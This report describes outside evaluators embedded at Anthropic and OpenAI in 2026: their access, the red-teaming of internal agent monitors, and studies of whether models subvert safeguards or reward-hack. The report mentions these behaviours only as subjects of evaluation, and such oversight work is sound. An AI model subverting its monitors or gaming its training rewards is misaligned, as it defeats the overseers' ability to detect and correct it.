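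Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An earlier pilot showed that evaluators can test a component this way. In March 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A later investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research was more limited, because the evaluators had six days on site and couldn't query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

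Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use the company's internal tools. This access could in principle include reward models and classifiers, but METR's first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic might also redact error rates for individual safeguards, because attackers could use those figures.

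OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Their work has a narrower scope:

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Announced work | Components it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitors, agreed in principle | Monitors |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether training encourages this | Monitors |
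| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | None; it assesses the tests |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training runs | None; it assesses the model |

The terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) include access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but don't mention reward models or the classifiers that protect the public product. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined.

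The assignment Apollo Research describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to testing the rewards. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, and one of its four questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. Answering that question well seems to require examining which responses the rewards favored, even if nobody has promised the team direct use of a reward model.

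Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or important changes. That schedule works better for masked flaws than a single review before release, because a change usually exposes them. Their proposed minimum scope covers monitors, security controls and model alignment, including reward hacking at every stage of a model's life. An evaluator with METR's access to responses from OpenAI's training run could already do part of this work. If the records include the scores, METR could regrade a sample of highly rewarded responses and estimate how often the reward was undeserved, without running the reward model.
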